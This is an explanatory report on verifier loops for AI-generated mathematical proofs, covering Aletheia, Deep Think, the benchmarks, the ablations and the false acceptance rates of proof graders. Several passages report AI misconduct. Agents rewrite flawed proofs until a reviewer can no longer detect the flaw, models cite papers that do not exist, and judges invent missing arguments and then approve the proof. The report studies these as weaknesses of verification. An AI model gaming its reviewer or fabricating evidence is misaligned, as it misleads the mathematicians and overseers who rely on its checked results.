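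*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes a related procedure that Google researchers had used. They prompted Gemini to review a cryptography paper, criticise its own review for invented errors, revise the review, and then criticise it again. The cryptography paper claimed a breakthrough, a way to produce very short proofs that a computation was done correctly. Gemini found that a definition required two digests to match for every random choice, while the construction made them match only with high probability. Two outside cryptographers confirmed that this invalidated the main theorem. The review also contained less relevant complaints, which a separate validator should remove.

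### Shared blind spots

The main objection to a verifier built on the same base model is that it will miss the same errors as the generator. If the model treats a false lemma as true, it may use the lemma when it writes a proof and accept it when it checks one. Repeating the check would not help. If a verifier misses 30 percent of wrong proofs and its mistakes are independent, all five of five checks would miss only about 0.2 percent of them, but if it misses the same proofs every time, five checks would still miss 30 percent.

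Real verifiers fall between these extremes. When Nie and colleagues increased the number of votes from 1 to 64, the share of wrong solutions that voting could reject rose and then levelled off. Huang and Yang ran Gemini and Grok with little randomness, which makes repeated answers more alike, so their five passes may be less independent than they look.

A checker can also adopt a mistake from the solution itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined judges that wrongly accepted answers to ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. In 89 to 100 percent of these cases, the judge had adopted the proposed rule and repeated the proposer's examples without testing the rule on the held-out grid. Hiding the thinking tokens does not prevent this, because the faulty idea is in the answer.

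Judges may also give too little weight to the steps. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that altering a number in the middle of a correct solution hardly changed how often model judges accepted it, whereas altering only the final answer cut acceptance by 75 and 64 percentage points for two of the three judges. Many research problems require a proof and have no final number to compare, so a verifier that relies on the final answer would have little basis for judging them.

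The simplest answer to the objection is to give the verifier a fresh context, as DeepMind did. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Rethlas, a research agent that works the same way and uses GPT-5.4 as both generator and verifier. The generator keeps its notes between attempts, but each draft goes to a new verifier that gets no information about how the draft was produced. The verifier has instructions to question skipped steps, check whether unused assumptions are really unnecessary, and look up cited theorems.

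A fresh context also hides who wrote the solution, which seems to affect how models judge it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that all ten models tested rated work labelled as their own higher than work labelled as another model's. But the same model still does the checking, so a fresh context can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

The checker can also solve the problem before it reads the solution. *VeryTrace* (2026) applies a version of this to reasoning traces. In one call, a model extracts the facts, assumptions and goal from the question without seeing the trace, so it can't invent an assumption to justify a wrong step.

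Solving the problem independently helps a checker only if it doesn't repeat the generator's mistake. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gave seven AI monitors reference answers along with 237 solutions to hard physics questions. A correct reference answer helped them catch solutions with wrong conclusions, but there was no sign that it helped them catch solutions that reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning. When the reference answer repeated the solution's mistake, the share of solutions the monitors flagged was 39 percentage points lower than with no reference. A verifier that first solves the problem itself and makes the same mistake as the generator could therefore do worse than one that checks the proof directly.

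Using a different model as the checker should make shared mistakes rarer, but not eliminate them. In 2026 three mathematicians wrote an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, an old problem in number theory. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify then found one using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra. One of the three mathematicians also worked on OSVerify, and a single case can't show how often this happens. But it suggests that models from different companies can overlook the same error, and that a better search method can matter more than a newer model.

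A checker can also test the method instead of rereading it. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a probe that treats a chain of calculations as a program and runs it on a slightly altered question. The probe then compares the result with the model's answer to that altered question. It exposed many failures that a check for internal consistency missed. A proof is harder to run on new inputs, but a verifier can still try special cases, such as the list containing only 5.

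### Balanced prompting

The wording of a prompt can bias the generator. "Prove that every number of the form 4*k* + 1 greater than 1 has a prime factor of that form" implies that the statement is true, so a model trained to produce answers may write a plausible proof, even though 21 is a counterexample. "Prove or refute" makes a counterexample as acceptable an answer as a proof. Luong and Mirrokni call this balanced prompting and recommend it to prevent confirmation bias.

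The mathematicians who gave Rethlas a 2017 conjecture about matroids, structures that generalise linear independence, asked it to prove or disprove the conjecture. It found a counterexample in just under five hours. Woodruff and colleagues also left the direction open, by asking Gemini to find and solve an open question in a paper on assigning items that arrive one at a time. The model chose a conjectured inequality and refuted it with an example of three items and two recipients, in which the side that should have been smaller came to about 20.43 and the other to 20.3.

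These cases show that models can refute a statement when the prompt allows it, but nobody ran the same problems with one-sided prompts for comparison. The method applies most naturally to the generator, though a verifier could also try to prove or refute each doubtful step instead of asking whether it looks right.

Balanced prompting doesn't help when the statement is true but the proof is bad, or when the model invents its evidence. Feng and colleagues asked a model without internet access to prove or disprove a statement about a particular knot, and the model based its proof on a theorem from a paper that does not exist.

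## The argument that the loop does better than more computing time

DeepMind built Aletheia because its researchers concluded that inference-time scaling (using more compute on each question) would not be enough for research mathematics. Feng and colleagues had run Deep Think with increasing amounts of compute on two sets of problems. On the harder set, it stopped improving while still failing most of the problems. They then adapted the whole system for research, which included training the model to use tools as well as building the loop.

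Their claim is fairly narrow. Write *A*(*m*, *C*) for the score that Deep Think reaches with base model *m* and compute *C*, and *L*(*m*) for Aletheia's score with the same model. Feng and colleagues report that

*L*(*m*) > *A*(*m*, *C*)

for every amount of compute *C* that they tested. They did not compare Aletheia with Deep Think running on a larger or better-trained model, so a developer can't conclude from this that building a loop is better than training a new model.

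### The steps of the argument

The case for the loop has four steps:

1. Deep Think's accuracy rises as it uses more compute, and then levels off.
2. The same happens on PhD-level exercises, but the accuracy levels off much lower.
3. The mistakes that remain ruin the long arguments that research requires.
4. A separate check removes some of these mistakes at similar or lower cost.

If all four are true, someone with a fixed model and a fixed budget should put part of the budget into checking instead of using it all on more lines of reasoning.

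A simple model shows why accuracy might level off. Suppose Deep Think writes *n* independent solutions to a problem, each correct with probability *p*. If at least one is correct, it picks a correct one with probability *s*. Its chance of returning a correct solution is then

*s*[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ].

With *p* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.4, ten solutions give a 26 percent chance of success and fifty give 40 percent. Further solutions add almost nothing, but a better checker raises this limit by increasing *s*.

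Accuracy can also level off because the model never finds the key idea. In that case *p* is zero, and no checker can help. How much the loop can gain depends on how many failures happen because the model finds a correct solution but doesn't pick it. A benchmark score doesn't separate these from failures to find one.

The third step has the weakest support. It relies on the impressions of mathematicians who assessed Deep Think and found that mistakes and hallucinations limited it on longer, more complex reasoning. Feng and colleagues give no error rates for proofs of different lengths, and neither benchmark requires a proof as long as a research paper.

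More compute did help solve at least one research question. Feng and two co-authors had calculated certain constants in arithmetic geometry for a paper of their own, and the problem went into an internal DeepMind benchmark. No model could solve it at first, but the attempts got visibly better with more compute, and eventually the version of Deep Think that won the Olympiad gold medal solved it. The three mathematicians preferred its solution to their own and used it in the paper. The model also changed during this period, so the improvement wasn't due to compute alone.

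### The two benchmarks

The Olympiad-level benchmark is IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a set of 30 proof problems that DeepMind developed while preparing for the 2025 Olympiad. Graders give each solution zero to seven points, as at the Olympiad, according to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). The maximum is therefore 210 points, and one complete solution is worth 3.3 percentage points. The published subscores imply that 18 of the problems are new, six are altered versions of the 2024 Olympiad problems, and six come from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

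One of the altered problems has a player move a stone across a grid with 3,002 rows and 3,001 columns. Every row except the first and last has one hidden trap, and no column has more than one. A player who hits a trap loses a point and returns to the start. The solver has to prove that the player can always reach the last row while losing at most two points. The base model's training data extends past the 2024 Olympiad, so it may have seen the original problem. This could raise the scores, but it should help Deep Think and Aletheia about equally when they share a base model.

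FutureMath Basic is an internal benchmark of PhD-level exercises. DeepMind has not released the set, and the main paper doesn't give its size. It does print one problem, about the Potts model from statistical physics. Each of *N* sites takes one of *q* values, and a parameter β sets how strongly the sites prefer to agree. When β is small, the values are evenly mixed. The problem asks for the largest β at which a formula based on even mixing still holds, and the answer is

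2(*q* − 1)/(*q* − 2) · log(*q* − 1).

For *q* = 3, the threshold is 4 log 2, or about 2.77. At the threshold, the quantity that decides which mixture dominates is about 1.561 for both an even mixture and a lopsided one in which two thirds of the sites share a value. Above it, the lopsided mixture dominates. A graduate student who knew the standard methods could solve this exercise, so it is well short of open research. Deep Think made almost no progress on it, while Aletheia solved it.

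To draw the curves, Feng and colleagues ran Deep Think once on each problem at each level of compute, with tools turned off, and had human experts grade every solution. With only one run, they couldn't choose the best of several attempts. Human grading was also sensible, because the automatic grader that Luong and colleagues had built matched human graders imperfectly. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.93 across 14 public models on the advanced problems, but only at 0.87 across 170 internal DeepMind systems on the benchmark.

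### What the curves show

Feng and colleagues plot the score against compute, which doubles with each step to the right. On the Olympiad-level problems, accuracy rose substantially as compute grew by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. Deep Think needed 2⁸ units to solve the problem about the stone, and 2⁷ units to solve another altered 2024 problem, with a small mistake.

The text descriptions that Luong and Mirrokni published with their charts give approximate values for the January curves. The table compares these values with Aletheia's scores on the same base model.

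| Benchmark | Deep Think, July 2025 (best) | Deep Think, January 2026 (best) | Aletheia |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced | 65.7% | about 90% | 95.1% |
| FutureMath Basic | not reported | about 38% | about 46% |

These results support the first two steps of the argument. On the exercises, the January version of Deep Think started at zero and reached 30 percent fairly early. It then fluctuated before climbing to about 38 percent, less than half its best Olympiad-level score. The uneven curve makes it hard to tell whether accuracy had levelled off or was still rising slowly.

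Aletheia appears on each chart as a single star, because the researchers couldn't fix its compute in advance. So nobody outside DeepMind can see how its accuracy changes with compute. Its accuracy might level off too, perhaps only slightly above the star.

The two publications also describe the compute saving differently. Luong and Mirrokni write that Aletheia achieved higher reasoning quality with less compute. Feng and colleagues write that it outperformed Deep Think at similar and larger amounts of compute. The second wording is safer, since the amount of compute Aletheia uses varies from problem to problem.

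### Why several scores circulate

In the main paper, Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia, using the same base model as Deep Think, scored 95.07 percent overall on Olympiad-level problems. The chart in DeepMind's announcement shows a lower score, just above 90 percent.

The phrase "up to 90%" in that announcement refers to Deep Think, although a quick reader could easily take it for Aletheia's score.

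InfoQ's *Google's Aletheia Advances the State of the Art of Fully Autonomous Agentic Math Research* gives a score of about 91.9 percent, which is 193 of the 210 points and fits the chart. That is nearly seven points below 95.07 percent, about the value of one complete solution, so different grades on one or two proofs could explain the difference.

Wizwand's leaderboard page *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench* lists the same 91.9 percent for Aletheia and 76.7 percent for Gemini 3 Deep Think. The loop may not account for all of this 15-point gap, because 76.7 percent is far below the top of DeepMind's own January curve. That version of Deep Think probably ran with much less compute or on a different model.

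### How much of the lead could be chance

A lead of five percentage points on IMO-ProofBench Advanced could come from a lucky run. It amounts to about 10.5 points out of 210, or one and a half complete solutions. Suppose a model always solves 24 of the 30 problems and has an even chance of solving each of the other six. Its average score is 90 percent, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points from one run to the next.

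Luck probably raised Deep Think's best score, though, because it is the highest of several noisy scores from runs at different levels of compute. Aletheia still beat that score. Aletheia's lead was larger on FutureMath Basic, at about eight points, even though it returned solutions to fewer than 60 percent of those problems. We don't know how many problems that benchmark contains, so we can't work out how many extra solutions eight points represent.

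Another test on the same 30 problems used Huang and Yang's pipeline. Luong and colleagues scored Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without it in the summer of 2025, before DeepMind announced Aletheia.

| Problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 18 new problems | 15.9% | 17.5% |
| Six altered 2024 Olympiad problems | 7.1% | 19.1% |
| Six problems from the 2025 USA Olympiad | 33.3% | 52.4% |
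| All 30 | 17.6% | 24.8% |

The pipeline added 15 points out of 210, with 13 coming from the 12 problems based on past contests and only two from the new problems. Luong and colleagues suspect overfitting when a system does much better on the USA Olympiad problems than on new ones, and they cite this pipeline as an example. A weak generator would also explain the small gain on new problems. If Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely found the key idea for a new problem, the verifier had few correct solutions to approve.

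So a loop much like Aletheia's did little for this model on unfamiliar problems, although Huang and Yang reported large gains on the 2025 Olympiad. The benefit seems to depend on whether the model can already write a correct proof some of the time.

### The ablation on 13 Erdős problems

Feng and colleagues also ran Deep Think on research problems, in experiments they call ablations. It used the same base model as Aletheia and the compute setting from the 2025 Olympiad. The first experiment used the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved in its run on 700. Deep Think solved eight of them, using almost exactly twice as much compute per problem as Aletheia on average.

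At face value, Aletheia solved five more problems with half the computing time, but the results look different when we separate the problems by how it solved them.

| How Aletheia succeeded | Problems | Solved by Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| It found a new solution to all or part of the problem | 4 | 3 |
| It found its own proof, and people later found one in the literature | 4 | 4 |
| It found that the literature already contained a solution | 5 | 1 |

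Deep Think solved seven of the eight problems that Aletheia had solved by constructing an argument itself. Four of Deep Think's five failures were problems that Aletheia had solved by finding a published result. The main paper doesn't specify whether Deep Think could search the web in this experiment. If it couldn't, search may explain most of Aletheia's advantage here. Otherwise, Aletheia was better at finding and using the right paper, and its verifier may have helped by rejecting drafts that failed to do so.

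The researchers' choice of problems also favours Aletheia. Two equally good agents might each have a 60 percent chance of solving any problem in some group. If we keep only the problems that one of them solved, that agent scores 100 percent by construction, and the other scores about 60 percent, or about eight out of 13. We might therefore expect Deep Think's result even if it were no worse than Aletheia. A fair test would run both on all 700 problems, since Deep Think might have solved some that Aletheia missed.

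The same selection distorts the cost. Aletheia stops as soon as its verifier approves a solution, so its successful runs tend to be short, while a failed run may continue to the limit. In the full run, it returned a candidate for 212 problems and nothing for the other 488. Suppose that each of the 212 runs cost one unit, like the average of the 13, and that Deep Think costs two units on every problem. If a failed run costs *x* units, Aletheia's average over all 700 problems is

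(212 + 488*x*)/700.

This exceeds two whenever *x* is greater than about 2.4. So if failed runs used at least two and a half times as much compute as successful ones, Aletheia used more compute than Deep Think would have on the full set. The main paper doesn't give the compute used by the failed runs, which would settle this.

### The ablation on five research papers

The second ablation used the prompts behind five research papers that Aletheia or Deep Think had contributed to. This time the two agents used about the same total compute. Feng and colleagues count three successes for Deep Think.

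| Subject of the paper | Deep Think's result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic volumes | Correct |
| Eigenweights, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry | Failed on all three prompts |
| Independence polynomials, which describe systems of particles that repel each other | Solved the first prompt, but failed on the second and more important one |
| A generalisation of Erdős problem 1051 | Essentially succeeded, though the researchers could not repeat the original exchange exactly |
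| Robust Markov decision processes, a model of decisions under uncertainty | Proved a satisfactory bound, weaker than Aletheia's |

Deep Think's Olympiad version had already solved the problems behind the papers on arithmetic volumes and decision processes, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had proved the inequality that the first independence polynomials prompt asked for. This set of problems was not selected solely by Aletheia's successes, so it is a somewhat fairer test than the Erdős problems.

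The two failures are the best evidence in the paper that the loop adds something on research questions. The second prompt on independence polynomials asked for a much harder extension of the inequality. Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo, who wrote the paper on independence polynomials, also tried this prompt on other models and found only Aletheia's output useful. It gave them an outline and several key lemmas, and they worked out the proofs. Checking for errors doesn't obviously explain this success, since they valued the overall strategy. The verifier may have helped by rejecting weaker strategies, or this may just have been a lucky run.

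The three eigenweight prompts provide less evidence than three independent problems would, because Aletheia used variants of the same techniques for all three. An agent that never thought of those techniques would probably fail on all of them. Feng and colleagues report one outcome for each prompt and no repeated runs, so their results don't show how often either agent would succeed.

### Effects that the experiments did not separate

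Both ablations remove the whole scaffold. Feng and colleagues do not report removing only the reviser, only the verifier or only the option to start again. The appendices to the main paper contain worked examples from FutureMath and the Olympiads, but no further comparisons.

Three more experiments could separate these effects. One would let Deep Think write many solutions and have Aletheia's verifier choose among them, with no revision. If this matched the full loop, most of the benefit would come from better selection. Another would send every flawed draft back to the generator instead of the reviser, to measure what repairs contribute. A third would let Deep Think stop early on easy problems and use the compute this saves on hard ones, as Aletheia does, because some of the loop's efficiency may come from this uneven distribution.

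Web search probably complicates this comparison most. The researchers drew Deep Think's curves without giving it tools, but Aletheia used search to solve the Potts problem, according to the appendix. Its solution cites a 2005 paper on phase transitions in the Potts model. Some of Aletheia's eight-point lead on FutureMath Basic may therefore come from access to the literature. Its lead was smaller, about five points, on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, where neither agent had internet access.

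Training also affected how useful search was. Feng and colleagues report that internet access alone was not enough to stop the model from inventing citations. After they trained it extensively to use tools, it made up far fewer papers and authors, though it still sometimes cited a real paper for a result that wasn't in it. Running Python code reduced calculation errors only slightly. Someone who copied the loop without the training in tool use might get a smaller benefit.

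### Better base models

The largest improvement reported in the main paper came from a new model. The January 2026 version of Deep Think needed about 100 times less compute than the July 2025 version to reach the same score on IMO-ProofBench Advanced.

The best score also rose from 65.7 percent to about 90 percent, an increase of about 24 points in six months. Adding the loop to the January model raised the score by about five points. This comparison understates the loop's benefit a little, because a score of 90 percent leaves little room for improvement. FutureMath Basic left much more room, and the loop raised the score there by about eight points, though search may have contributed.

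A plateau is therefore specific to one model. In July 2025, Deep Think's score on Olympiad-level problems levelled off at about two thirds of the points as it used more compute. DeepMind's researchers responded by training the model further, and the next version scored well above that level. Further training might also get past the plateau on FutureMath Basic.

On the sixth problem of the 2025 Olympiad, more compute helped only once the model was good enough to use it. The July model made no meaningful progress, even with extreme amounts of compute, while the January model outlined a proof at 4,096 units.

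This weakens the practical case for the loop without contradicting DeepMind's claim about a fixed model. If the next model avoids most of the mistakes the verifier was catching, a developer may not need a separate verifier for long. Until then, a developer can use both methods, as DeepMind did.

### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

OpenAI provided the strongest evidence for that possibility on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems,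 and most results averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking compute.

That is a success rate of about 9 percent on mostly open problems, apparently without a separate generator, verifier and reviser. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that research mathematics needs an outer loop like Aletheia's. DeepMind based its conclusion on models from late 2025 and early 2026, and by October a stronger model could do a great deal with one prompt.

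Cost seems to have fallen too. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of the company's Astra model found solutions to ten open problems using about $2,000 worth of tokens, or about $200 per problem.

However, a model given a single prompt and three hours to think can still write a proof, look for errors and start again several times. Reinforcement learning may teach a model to do this without a scaffold like Aletheia's. If so, the release is evidence against the need for a separate verifier, but it supports the idea that checking is worth the compute.

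The prompt may also do some of what the scaffold does. Scientific American quoted the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland as saying that most of a prompt OpenAI had released with another proof was "scaffolding" meant to make the model put in the necessary effort. The October prompts may have been simpler, but "one prompt" can contain more than a statement of the problem.

A person or a program also had to separate the 372 results from the failures on the other 3,600 or so problems. In Aletheia, the verifier does this before a person sees the solution. The number of prompts reflects only the work of finding results, not of deciding which ones to publish. A direct test would run OpenAI's model on the same 4,000 problems with and without a separate verifier, using the same amount of compute each time.

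The release also contained errors that another check might have caught. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three the next day and revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

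## Declining to answer, and how often accepted proofs are wrong

A wrong proof that looks sound can take up more of a mathematician's time than no proof, because somebody has to find the error. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 200 AI-written solutions to contest problems step by step. The grading took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution, including repeat checks. The graders also had official solutions to compare with, which don't exist for open problems.

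Aletheia gives no answer when no candidate proof passes its verifier. It left four of the ten FirstProof problems unanswered. Feng and colleagues write that admitting failure in this way made their work with mathematicians more efficient. They also suspect that many researchers would accept fewer solved problems in return for greater accuracy. This is plausible, but they cite no survey or measurement to support it.

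Abstaining also has a drawback, because a user who sees only "No solution found" can't use any good ideas in the rejected draft. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes another DeepMind system, which lets the user read drafts that its reviewer agents have rejected. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave it an open question about finite groups. The system produced a proof and marked it as incorrect, but Lackenby thought the strategy was very clever and saw how to fill the gap the reviewer had found, which settled the question.

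### Accuracy on the problems Aletheia answered

If unanswered problems score zero, the overall score is the share of problems answered times the accuracy on those problems (the conditional accuracy).

| Benchmark | Share answered | Conditional accuracy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced | 29 of 30 | 96% | 93% |
| FutureMath Basic | under 60% | over 82% | about 46% |

Aletheia answered 29 of the 30 Olympiad-level problems and scored 96 percent on those, which gives an overall score of 93 percent. On the PhD-level exercises, it scored 46 percent overall and 82 percent on those it answered, which implies that it answered about 56 percent. Out of every 100 exercises, it would then solve 46, give a wrong solution to 10 and leave 44 unanswered. Most of the failures were therefore abstentions, which the overall score alone doesn't show.

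The 93 percent comes from the revised main paper, which attributes a score of 95 percent to a later run with the February base model. The earlier figure of 95.07 percent probably excluded the unanswered problem. The 29 answered problems carry 203 points, and 193 points is 95.07 percent of 203 but 91.9 percent of the full 210, so the two scores that circulated were probably the same result. On the January base model, Aletheia's lead over Deep Think's best score is then two or three percentage points instead of five, which makes luck a more likely explanation.

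### A simple model of the verifier

Conditional accuracy depends on the problems as well as the verifier. The following model, which is not from DeepMind's papers, shows why. Suppose each draft is correct with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts a correct draft with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*, its false acceptance rate.

An attempt can end in three ways. The verifier accepts a correct draft with probability *pt*, accepts a wrong draft with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, and otherwise rejects the draft. So an accepted draft is correct with probability

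*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If the agent makes up to *N* independent attempts, it returns something unless the verifier rejects every draft. The probability that it returns a proof is therefore

1 − (1 − *pt* − (1 − *p*)*f*)^*N*.

In this example, the verifier is right nine times out of ten on both kinds of draft, so *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, and the agent has up to ten attempts.

| | Exercises (*p* = 0.5) | Open problems (*p* = 0.02) |
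|---|---|---|
| Problems that return a proof | 99.9% | 71% |
| Returned proofs that are correct | 90% | 16% |
| Out of 100 problems | 90 correct, 10 wrong | 11 correct, 60 wrong, 29 unanswered |

The verifier is equally good in both columns. Its approval multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by *t*/*f*, which is 9 here, so even odds become 9 to 1 and odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49. A developer who tested this verifier on exercises would think it reliable, even though about five out of six proofs it accepted on open problems would be wrong.

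More attempts don't lower the share of accepted proofs that are wrong. With one attempt per problem, 100 open problems would yield about 2 correct proofs and 10 wrong ones. Ten attempts per problem would raise those numbers to about 11 and 60, so the agent would solve more problems, but experts would have six times as many proofs to read. Nie and colleagues measure the effort of review by the number of accepted proofs an expert has to read for each correct one, which is the inverse of the first formula. It is 1.1 for the exercises and 6.4 for the open problems.

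For 90 percent of accepted proofs to be correct at *p* = 0.02, the verifier could accept only about 0.2 percent of wrong drafts, or one in 500. The agent would then return a proof for only 18 percent of the problems. A reliable agent should therefore decline to answer most problems far beyond its ability, and there is reason to doubt the proofs of an agent that answers most of them. In its run on 700 Erdős problems, Aletheia returned 212 candidates, and DeepMind counted 13 of them as solving the problem.

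### Where the model is too simple

Real attempts are not independent, because the generator can miss the key idea every time and the verifier can repeat the same mistake. These two kinds of repetition have opposite effects. The table below uses the same averages (*p* = 0.02, *t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1) and ten attempts, and changes only how the successes and mistakes are spread over the problems.

| Assumption | Problems that return a proof | Returned proofs that are correct |
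|---|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 71% | 16% |
| Every draft is correct on 2% of problems, and none is on the rest | 66% | 3% |
| The verifier accepts every wrong draft on 10% of problems, and none on the rest | 25% | 61% |

In the second row, retries don't help on the unsolvable problems but still give the verifier ten chances to accept a wrong proof. In the third row, the verifier makes mistakes on only a few problems, so the agent can safely keep trying on the others. The figure of 16 percent could therefore be much too high or much too low. Measuring *f* on single drafts isn't enough to predict an agent's accuracy, because a developer also needs to know whether the verifier would accept a new wrong proof of a problem after just rejecting one.

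Revision raises *p* when it repairs a proof, but the verifier's objections may also steer the reviser toward errors the verifier misses. Zheng and colleagues saw this in the AI co-mathematician, whose agents have to satisfy their reviewers before they can finish. In what they call relatively rare cases, an agent that couldn't fix a flawed argument rewrote it until the reviewer could no longer detect the flaw. In other cases the agents and reviewers never agreed, and the reasoning got worse with each round. Aletheia's limit on attempts prevents an endless exchange, but it doesn't prevent a revision from hiding a flaw.

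Shared blind spots may also make *f* higher for Aletheia's own drafts than for proofs by other authors. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) gives some evidence for this. It tested a grader based on OpenAI's o3 model, which misgraded 28.9 percent of o3's own solutions, a higher rate than for any other model's. The grader also tended to mistake a fatal gap for a missing justification, an error that in Aletheia would send a hopeless draft to the reviser.

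### False acceptance on contest problems

DeepMind hasn't published *t* or *f* for Aletheia's verifier, but the FutureMath results give a rough idea. Aletheia failed to solve about 54 of every 100 exercises. On about 10 of those, nearly a fifth, the loop accepted and returned a wrong solution. The false acceptance rate for each draft must be lower if the verifier read several drafts per exercise. With ten independent wrong drafts per exercise, it would be about 2 percent.

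Researchers have directly measured how well other graders perform. Overall accuracy is a poor measure, because if only 2 percent of drafts are correct, a verifier that rejects everything is right 98 percent of the time. The term "false negative" can also mislead, because some papers use it for accepting a flawed proof and others for rejecting a sound one.

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three cheap open-weight models grade 1,000 proofs of Olympiad problems. Calculated from the published precision and recall, the false acceptance rates work out to about 10 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 18 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and 28 percent for Gemma-4-31B. When Grayzel passed a proof only if all three models approved it, the rate fell to 7 percent, but the share of correct proofs accepted also fell, to 78 percent. This trade-off suits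 an agent like Aletheia, because it can write another draft if a sound proof is rejected.

Even under that strict rule, about one in seven accepted proofs was wrong, in a collection where a third of all proofs were correct. If only 2 percent had been correct, about four in five accepted proofs would have been wrong at the same error rates. Grayzel's judges also had a reference solution for every problem, and Grayzel does not claim that the results hold for grading without one.

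In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models verify proofs without reference solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest balanced accuracy (the average of *t* and 1 − *f*), at 87.7 percent. If it rejected correct proofs at the same rate as it accepted wrong ones, it accepted about 12 percent of wrong proofs, close to the 10 percent in the worked example.

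A strict prompt that required step-by-step evaluation brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but they then rejected many correct proofs. A low false acceptance rate is therefore easy to get, and the number of correct proofs a model still accepts matters more.

Naik and colleagues also examined how wrong proofs got through. Sometimes the judge repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. At other times it noticed a gap, invented an argument to fill it and accepted the proof as if it had contained that argument. To exploit this gap-filling, the researchers used a prompt that asks the model to repair the proof, then reject the original if it needed a real repair. With this and 11 other specialised prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found nearly all of the errors in 140 wrong proofs, while the strictest single prompt found 108.

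Planted errors seem to be harder to grade. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted subtle mistakes into correct solutions to the 2025 USA Olympiad and compared models' grades with experts' grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, two experts agreed at 0.76, while the best model without a reference solution reached 0.53. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, some models were far too generous. Gemini 3 Pro's majority grades averaged between one and two points too high, out of seven.

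However, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the MathArena project, compared automated grades for the 2026 USA Olympiad with the grades after human review and found the automated ones accurate. But the strongest contestant, GPT-5.4, scored 95 percent, and even a lenient judge makes few mistakes when nearly all proofs are correct.

### False acceptance on research problems

Verifiers seem to get worse as the mathematics gets harder. Nie and colleagues measured how often verifiers accept wrong proofs when they may reject at most 10 percent of valid ones, which corresponds to *t* = 0.9 in the worked example. When OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged whole solutions by voting, it accepted 17 to 25 percent of wrong contest proofs and 51 percent of wrong FirstProof proofs. OSVerify, which proposes individual errors and then validates them, reduced these rates to 13 to 14 percent for contest proofs and 35 percent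 for FirstProof proofs. They deliberately chose weak models to imitate problems beyond a verifier's ability, so a stronger model should accept fewer wrong proofs.

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested a stronger judge, GPT-5.4, on 21 FirstProof proofs. Over three trials, it failed on an average of 2.3 of the 10 invalid proofs and wrongly rejected an average of 2.7 of the 11 valid ones. Sun counted the rejection of an invalid proof as a success only if the judge also located a real flaw, so GPT-5.4 may have accepted fewer than 2.3 invalid proofs on average. GPT-5.4 and two other baselines, both using OpenAI's Codex, accepted the same flawed proof by Aletheia.

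Sun's own agent has to write out each step in detail and support every outside theorem with a proof or a precise source. It rejected all 10 invalid proofs but failed to verify 3 valid ones. Ten invalid proofs are too few to establish a low false acceptance rate, because a verifier that accepts a quarter of wrong proofs would still reject ten in a row about 6 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when asked to find flaws, but Sun suspected that the model had seen FirstProof material in training.

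The table expresses these measurements in terms of *t* and *f*. The averages Pandit and colleagues published determine the values of GPT-5's two error rates, but not which value belongs to which type of error, so the table gives ranges.

| Study | Proofs | Judge | Correct proofs accepted (*t*) | Wrong proofs accepted (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayzel | Olympiad, with reference solutions | Three cheap models, all approving | 78% | 7% |
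| Grayzel | Olympiad, with reference solutions | Majority of the same three | 91% | 16% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Recent contests | GPT-5 | 86–94% | 6–14% |
| Nie and colleagues | Two contest sets | GPT-5-mini with OSVerify | at least 90% | 13–14% |
| Nie and colleagues | FirstProof | GPT-5-mini with OSVerify | at least 90% | 35% |
| Sun | FirstProof | GPT-5.4 | 76% | up to 23% |

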